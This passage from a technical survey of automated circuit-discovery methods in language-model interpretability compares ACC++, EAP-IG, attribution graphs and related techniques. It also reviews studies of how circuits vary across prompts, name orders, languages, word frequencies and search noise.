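Franco and colleagues intervened on ACC++ signals in three links of the IOI circuit: from Previous Token Heads to Induction Heads, from Induction Heads to S-Inhibition Heads, and from S-Inhibition Heads to Name Movers. Performance changed by tenths of its original value in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, but only by hundredths in Gemma-2 2B. Gemma may have more backup paths, so the small effect doesn't mean that the signals are wrong. But there is also no overlap score for Gemma, so the accuracy of ACC++ is least certain in the largest model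 studied.

Neuron circuits and attribution graphs have stronger evidence from larger models. One experiment found a single neuron that switched Llama 3.1 8B's answers about state capitals, and another ablated every feature in 20 graphs. Neither experiment shows how much of the answer comes from parts that the circuit omits.

### The methods side by side

The table lists what each method needs to find a circuit, and the best evidence for its accuracy. ACDC and EAP-IG are there for comparison. "Altered runs" means the search runs the model with changed activations, and "dictionary" covers both SAEs and transcoders.

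| Method | Second prompt | Altered runs | Dictionary | Unit of analysis | Passes | Largest model tested | Best evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Yes | Yes | No | Heads and MLPs, whole task | One forward per edge | GPT-2 Small | All 68 Greater-Than edges were in the manual circuit |
| EAP-IG | Yes | Interpolated inputs only | No | Heads and MLPs, whole task | Several forward and backward | Llama-3.1 8B | CMD of 0.04 or less on IOI in four models |
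| Information flow routes | No | No | No | Heads and MLPs, one prompt | One forward | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 on MIB's known circuit |
| CD-T | No, but needs a reference set | For pruning | No | Heads, whole task | About one forward per candidate head, repeated | Llama 3.2 3B | 97% area under the ROC curve against manual circuits |
| RelP without pairs | No | No | No | Neurons, one prompt or whole task | One forward, one backward | Qwen3 32B | More faithful and complete than integrated gradients in Llama 3.1 8B |
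| ACC++ | No | No | No | Signals to heads, one prompt | One forward | Gemma-2 2B | Overlap with earlier circuits in GPT-2 Small |
| He and colleagues | No | No | Yes | SAE features, one prompt | One forward | Othello-GPT | Overlap of 0.68 with direct patching |
| Attribution graphs | No | No | Yes | Transcoder features, one prompt | One forward, then linear attribution | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rank correlation of 0.72 with measured effects |
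| Query circuits | Yes | Yes | No | Heads and MLPs, one prompt | Ten EAP-IG searches and ten test runs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Faithfulness (NDF) of about 0.6 with 1.3% of edges |
| Learned constants and edges | No | Yes | No | Heads and MLPs, whole task | Many training steps | GPT-2 Small | Component ranking correlates at 0.91 with patching |
| Causal head gating | No | Yes | No | Heads, whole task | Many training steps | Llama 3.1 8B | Removing single heads had the expected effects |

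The methods can't be ranked by the last column, because its numbers measure different things on different tasks. Some of the evidence comes from smaller models than the largest one tested. For example, the correlation for attribution graphs comes from Ameisen and colleagues' research model, not Haiku.

Describing a method takes more than one column of the table. Nam and colleagues' method, for example, needs no prompt pairs but runs the model many times with altered heads. ACC++ has the fewest requirements, and RelP needs only one additional backward pass, but the two explain nearly opposite things.

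### Explaining attention or explaining MLPs

An attention head's contribution depends on where it attends and on what it finds there. Suppose that a head puts 0.8 of its attention on a name, and that the value it reads there would add 5 to a logit at full attention. The head then adds 4. Removing an earlier component $X$ lowers the attention to 0.2 and the value to 3, so the head adds only 0.6. The total effect of $X$ through this head is 3.4. Changing only one factor at a time gives:

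| What removing $X$ changes | Fall in the head's contribution |
|---|---|
| The value only | 0.8 × (5 − 3) = 1.6 |
| The attention only | (0.8 − 0.2) × 5 = 3.0 |
| Both | (0.8 × 5) − (0.2 × 3) = 3.4 |

Methods that hold attention fixed, including information flow routes, relevance patching on neurons and basic attribution graphs, can detect only the effect on the value. ACC++ would detect that $X$ supports the head's attention, but it measures that effect in attention weight, not logits. The two effects add up to 4.6, more than the true total, because the value matters less once the attention has fallen. Running both kinds of method on the same prompt would give a fuller picture of the circuit, but researchers couldn't simply add the scores.

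Letting ordinary gradients pass through the attention weights doesn't fully solve the problem, because a gradient gives little information about why a head attends to a token when it attends very strongly. The slope of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1 - A)$, which is 0.16 when $A$ is 0.8 but about 0.01 when $A$ is 0.99. ACC++ avoids this by integrating from uniform attention to the real pattern.

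However, ACC++ can't trace what happens inside an MLP, so it can't show what led MLP 17 to write its signal in the Dallas example. Relevance patching found neurons for the steps in answering a similar question in Llama, but it didn't trace how those neurons influence where heads attend.

The two approaches could in principle be combined. The strength of an ACC++ signal is a single number, so relevance patching could use it as the metric in place of the logit and score the neurons that contributed to the signal. The resulting trace would include the errors of both methods and would need its own test of faithfulness.

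Which approach matters more depends on the task. IOI depends heavily on where the heads attend, while subject–verb agreement probably depends more on the values at those positions. CD-T partly accounts for changes in both attention and values, but its published circuits leave out the MLPs.

### Correct answers and wrong ones

Most of the evidence concerns prompts that the model answers correctly. Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits only for prompts on which the model predicted the right name, and MIB excludes any model that gets more than a quarter of a task wrong. These circuits are easier to check because researchers know what the model should have computed. But good scores on these tests don't show how well the methods explain errors, where a single-prompt explanation might be especially useful.

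Query circuits are an exception, because Wu and Barez included exam questions on which the model ranked a wrong option above the correct one. CMD and NDF penalise a circuit for answering these questions correctly, while CPR rewards it.

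## From the circuit of one prompt to the mechanism of a task

A circuit traced on one prompt may show how the model does a task in general, or only how it handled that wording and those names. Averaging over many prompts removes the peculiarities of each one, but it can also hide real differences between them. Suppose the model relies on edge A for half of the prompts and edge B for the other half. Each edge scores 4 when it is used and 0 otherwise, while edge C scores 2.5 on every prompt. The averages are 2 for A, 2 for B and 2.5 for C, so C ranks first although it isn't the most important edge on any prompt. A circuit that contains both A and B also describes a computation that the model never performs.

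### Clusters of IOI circuits

Franco and colleagues compared the circuits that ACC++ found for individual prompts. ACC++ traces the signals behind each attention decision. They generated 100 IOI prompts for each of 30 templates, which covered 15 wordings in both ABBA and BABA order, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

They described each circuit as a set of pairs, where a pair is an edge together with the channel (singular vector) that carries its signal. GPT-2 Small has 658,944 possible pairs, from 10,296 edges with 64 channels each. The Jaccard distance between circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ is

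$$d = 1 - \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|} .$$

For example, take two circuits with three pairs each:

| Edge | Channel in circuit 1 | Channel in circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 2 | 5 |
| A to D | 1 | 1 |

The circuits contain four distinct pairs in total and share two of them, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If we ignored the channels, the circuits' edges would be identical and the distance would be 0. In the real data too, the groups of prompts became easier to separate when Franco and colleagues compared edges instead of components, and easier still when they compared pairs.

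To find groups, they used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every circuit on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance. The three models gave different results:

- GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and wording made no clear difference within them.
- Pythia-160M's circuits formed smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order.
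- Gemma-2 2B's circuits tended to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several groups mixed both orders and wordings.

Franco and colleagues picked the most typical circuit in each group, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. They added up the signals that each attention head receives and compared the sums between circuits. In GPT-2 Small, head 5.9 receives nearly the same signals in both name orders. Head 9.9, a Name Mover, receives very different signals. At the last token, its signals from the two orders have a negative cosine similarity, meaning they point in partly opposite directions.

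The automatic descriptions suggest a reason. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name is the second of the two. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token, so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". In ABBA sentences, the correct name comes first, so this cue would mark the wrong name. The signals in those sentences have vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in parallel structures that repeat an earlier element.

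Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms that use the same head. A negative similarity could also come from one mechanism whose signal takes opposite values for "first" and "second". The patching experiments of Wang and colleagues fit this explanation, because reversing the position information in the S-Inhibition Heads' output pushed the model towards the wrong name. But a signal that only changed sign would use the same edge and channel in both orders, and the clusters show that the edges and channels also differ between the orders.

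In Pythia-160M, the clusters are weaker evidence of different mechanisms. When Franco and colleagues compared typical circuits for "working at the" and "commuting to the", most of the strongest matches were between the same heads with nearly the same signals, applied to different names and objects. The two wordings seem to produce separate clusters even though much of the computation is the same.

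### The same task in four languages

The study also ran IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order, then by language within each order. The model uses many of the same components in all four languages, but the signals between them are often specific to one language. *The Same But Different* had earlier used patching to find shared components across languages for IOI.

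Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others, so Franco and colleagues tested whether related languages have more similar circuits. For each pair of languages, they averaged the distance between circuits for matching prompts. They compared these averages with two distances from URIEL+, a database of language features. The correlation was 0.83 with syntactic distance and 0.88 with distance in the family tree of languages. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

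Four languages give only six pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.83 would run from about 0.06 to 0.98. They aren't independent, because each language appears in three of them. English is also the only language that isn't Romance, so a single difference between English and the rest could produce most of the correlation. The second model doesn't solve this problem, since it uses the same six pairs. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

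### Different circuits with the same function

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were, whereas Franco and colleagues changed the name order, the wording or the language. In their main task, copying, Makou and colleagues gave the model five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model was supposed to continue with the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the model's training data. A fifth condition sampled words in proportion to their frequency. All the words were lowercase, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths.

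They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For every model and condition, they generated three separate sets of prompts and searched for a circuit in each, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows the Jaccard similarity (one minus the distance) between circuits, and how accurately the circuits did the task:

| Model | Similarity within a band | Similarity between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
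|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But the circuits did almost as well on other bands as on their own. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. A researcher who compared only the circuits' edges could conclude that the model processes rare and common words differently.

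In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. Edges that appeared in only one condition were mostly due to chance in the search. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three searches for that condition, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges that all conditions shared.

Another test added a band's specific edges to the core that all five conditions share. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the same band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. But in every model, the gain on the same band equals the whole gap between the core and a full circuit, even though the paper reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including many that other bands share.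 If so, it shows again that whole circuits transfer, but doesn't isolate the effect of the band-specific edges.

Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the last token with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The swap worked best in late layers, such as the last of 12 in Pythia-160M. The stream may already contain the answer by then, so the swap is weak evidence about how the model found it.

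The control experiment is more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depend on different components. Circuits found by the same search had a similarity of 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules. They were nearly perfect on their own rule but only 58% accurate on the other, in a choice between two answers. The transfer test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

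A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave the same overall result as the one on copying. Only Pythia-410M's circuits did reliably better on their own band, but the difference was just 0.019.

#### Keeping edges or keeping components

The result also depends on how researchers test a circuit. In an edge-level test, only the chosen edges carry values from the original prompt. A source-level test is more permissive because, if a component has at least one edge in the circuit, all its outgoing edges carry original values. For example, if a circuit contains one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, the other 49 also carry original values in a source-level test.

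In Pythia-1.4B, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 0.12 in the edge-level test and about 0.97 in the source-level test. A researcher who ran only the source-level test would find the core almost perfect and miss the many ways of completing it. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level tests, at least three searches for each condition, and testing every circuit on every condition before calling two mechanisms different.

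The study by Makou and colleagues doesn't contradict the split by name order in GPT-2 Small, because name order changes where the answer is, while word frequency leaves the copying rule unchanged. Their edges also connect whole components without separating token positions or the features an edge carries, so an edge that carried different signals in two bands would appear in both circuits as the same edge. They acknowledge this limit and cite head 9.9 as evidence that a shared component can do different computations. They also note that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether circuits from one name order work on the other.

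### One circuit for several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues asked the opposite question, whether a single circuit can combine separate mechanisms. They used EAP-IG to find three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 5% of the model's edges. One was for addition, one was for entity binding, and one was for an equal mixture of both tasks. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them.

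| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful as the separate ones, although neither separate circuit worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A circuit's high faithfulness on a dataset therefore doesn't show that the model handles all the prompts in that dataset the same way.

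The same thing can happen within a task that researchers defined by hand. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as IOI with two and with three people. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, and only one did in 86. One-way transfer may just mean that one circuit contains most of the other. Makou and colleagues found a milder form of this asymmetry in the copying task, where the larger circuits for rare words worked better on common words than the circuits for common words did on rare ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

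In the remaining seven pairs, neither circuit transferred, which is the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. But the comparison accounts only for chance variation in the test prompts. It doesn't include repeated searches on new prompts of the same variant, which would show how much two circuits for one variant can differ in faithfulness.

#### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the prompts first and then finds a circuit for each group. Their version works as follows:

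1. Score every edge with EAP-IG on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Use k-means clustering to group prompts with similar numbers.
5. Average the scores within each group and build one circuit per group.

For GPT-2 Small, the method sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits were faithful on their own task, but their faithfulness was close to zero on nearly all prompts from the other. When Rai and colleagues split the same data at random, each resulting circuit worked on both tasks.

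Within a task, the grouping was less reliable. The grouping largely separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. The resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of these pairs and a weaker one in another, while random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also set the number of groups in these experiments to the known number of variants, which someone with unlabelled data couldn't do.

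The method doesn't assume that a dataset has one mechanism, but it still needs a corrupted version of every prompt to compute EAP-IG scores and to measure faithfulness. A different grouping step could make the corrupted prompts unnecessary for everything except measuring faithfulness. Clustering ACC++ circuits, for example, uses only the original prompts.

### How much of the variation is noise

Before interpreting a difference between circuits, researchers need to know how much variation the search method itself adds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separate this from variation in the model. When they patched every edge of GPT-2 Small exactly, one prompt at a time, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the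 mean, so the approximation added considerable noise to the existing differences between prompts.

They then ran EAP-IG many times on changed sets of prompts, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. The error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's:

| Change to the prompts | Average similarity of circuits | Average error |
|---|---|---|
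| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from a related source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. One reason may be that a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. The rows also don't cover exactly the same tasks, because the study had no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small.

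Technical settings also affected which circuit was found. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges, which shared only 3 edges but had similar errors of 19% and 20%. On IOI, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that fail this often don't capture the model's mechanism, so we can learn little about it from their low similarity.

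Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the prompts at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average similarity exceeds 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. Their measure counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core and changing edges around it could still score poorly. Wu and Barez's query circuits may be such a case, since the circuits for one IOI query and its paraphrases shared a core of edges.

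Per-prompt methods such as ACC++ avoid the noise from sampling prompts, because they don't average over a dataset and they give the same circuit each time they trace a prompt. But they still need a threshold for when to stop tracing, and two similar computations will look different if a signal is just above the threshold on one prompt and just below it on another.

### Averaging over token positions

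Most automatic methods also combine an edge's scores across all the tokens of a prompt. Suppose three edges have these scores:

| Edge | Scores at different positions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and −5 | 0 |
| B | 8 at one position | 8 |
| C | 1 at each of ten positions | 10 |

Edge A disappears because its effects cancel, and edge C outranks edge B although C never matters much anywhere. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Preventing the cancellation changed 17% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 4% when they repeated the same ranking on different prompts. The second problem had an effect of almost the same size.

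Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. For attention between two positions, it recalculates the head's output with one query, key or value taken from the counterfactual prompt, then multiplies the change in output by the gradient. On Greater-Than, PEAP's circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary EAP circuits and were about as faithful.

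Prompts of different lengths need a further step, because the fifth token may be a verb in one and a name in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject of a sentence, even if one has more tokens. Their method, PEAP, adds up the scores within each span and averages them over the prompts. A language model can create and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. PEAP still needs counterfactual prompts.

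Combining positions can make two mechanisms look like one. If the model uses an edge at the first name in ABBA and at the second in BABA, a circuit that ignores positions contains the same edge for both. In the copying study, such circuits might transfer between bands more easily than position-specific ones. Makou and colleagues checked how the scores of shared edges were spread over the repeated words and found a real but very small difference between bands.

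### Telling the explanations apart

Two circuits can differ because the model uses different mechanisms, because it has one mechanism with interchangeable parts, or because the search is noisy. We can't tell which from the number of shared edges. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands had a similarity of 0.37 but worked on one another's prompts. The seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred had a median similarity of 0.45. Although the models and circuit sizes differ, these results show that similarity can be low whether or not the circuits transfer.

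Three tests would give different results for each explanation:

| Test | Different mechanisms | Interchangeable parts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on new prompts of the same kind | The same circuit returns | The circuit may change | The circuit changes |
| Use one group's circuit on the other group | It fails | It works | It works if the stable edges are enough |
| Remove the edges found only in one group's circuit | Only that group gets worse | Little changes until the substitutes are gone too | Little changes, even after removing both sets |

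The copying circuits pass the second test, which is evidence against different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues say that their results support both noise and the existence of several equally good minimal circuits, but don't establish that the model has independent routes. Removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the remaining edges can't have contained a complete second circuit. Any interchangeable parts must depend on edges that the circuits share.

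The results of these tests also depend on the unit of analysis. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were consistent within a task, but ablating one task's circuit hurt another task about as much as the task it came from. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to a task but far less consistent within it. Analyzing only whole components can therefore make different tasks seem to share a mechanism, while analyzing single neurons can make one task seem to use several.

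For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the clean split over thousands of prompts makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but the evidence still lacks an intervention that compares the two name orders. One could remove the signals that occur only in BABA circuits from both kinds of prompt. If the orders use different mechanisms, BABA answers should get worse and ABBA answers should hardly change. To test whether head 9.9 instead reads one signal with two possible values, one could give it the ABBA signal on a BABA prompt. If it then attends to the first name instead of the second, the two orders share at least that step.
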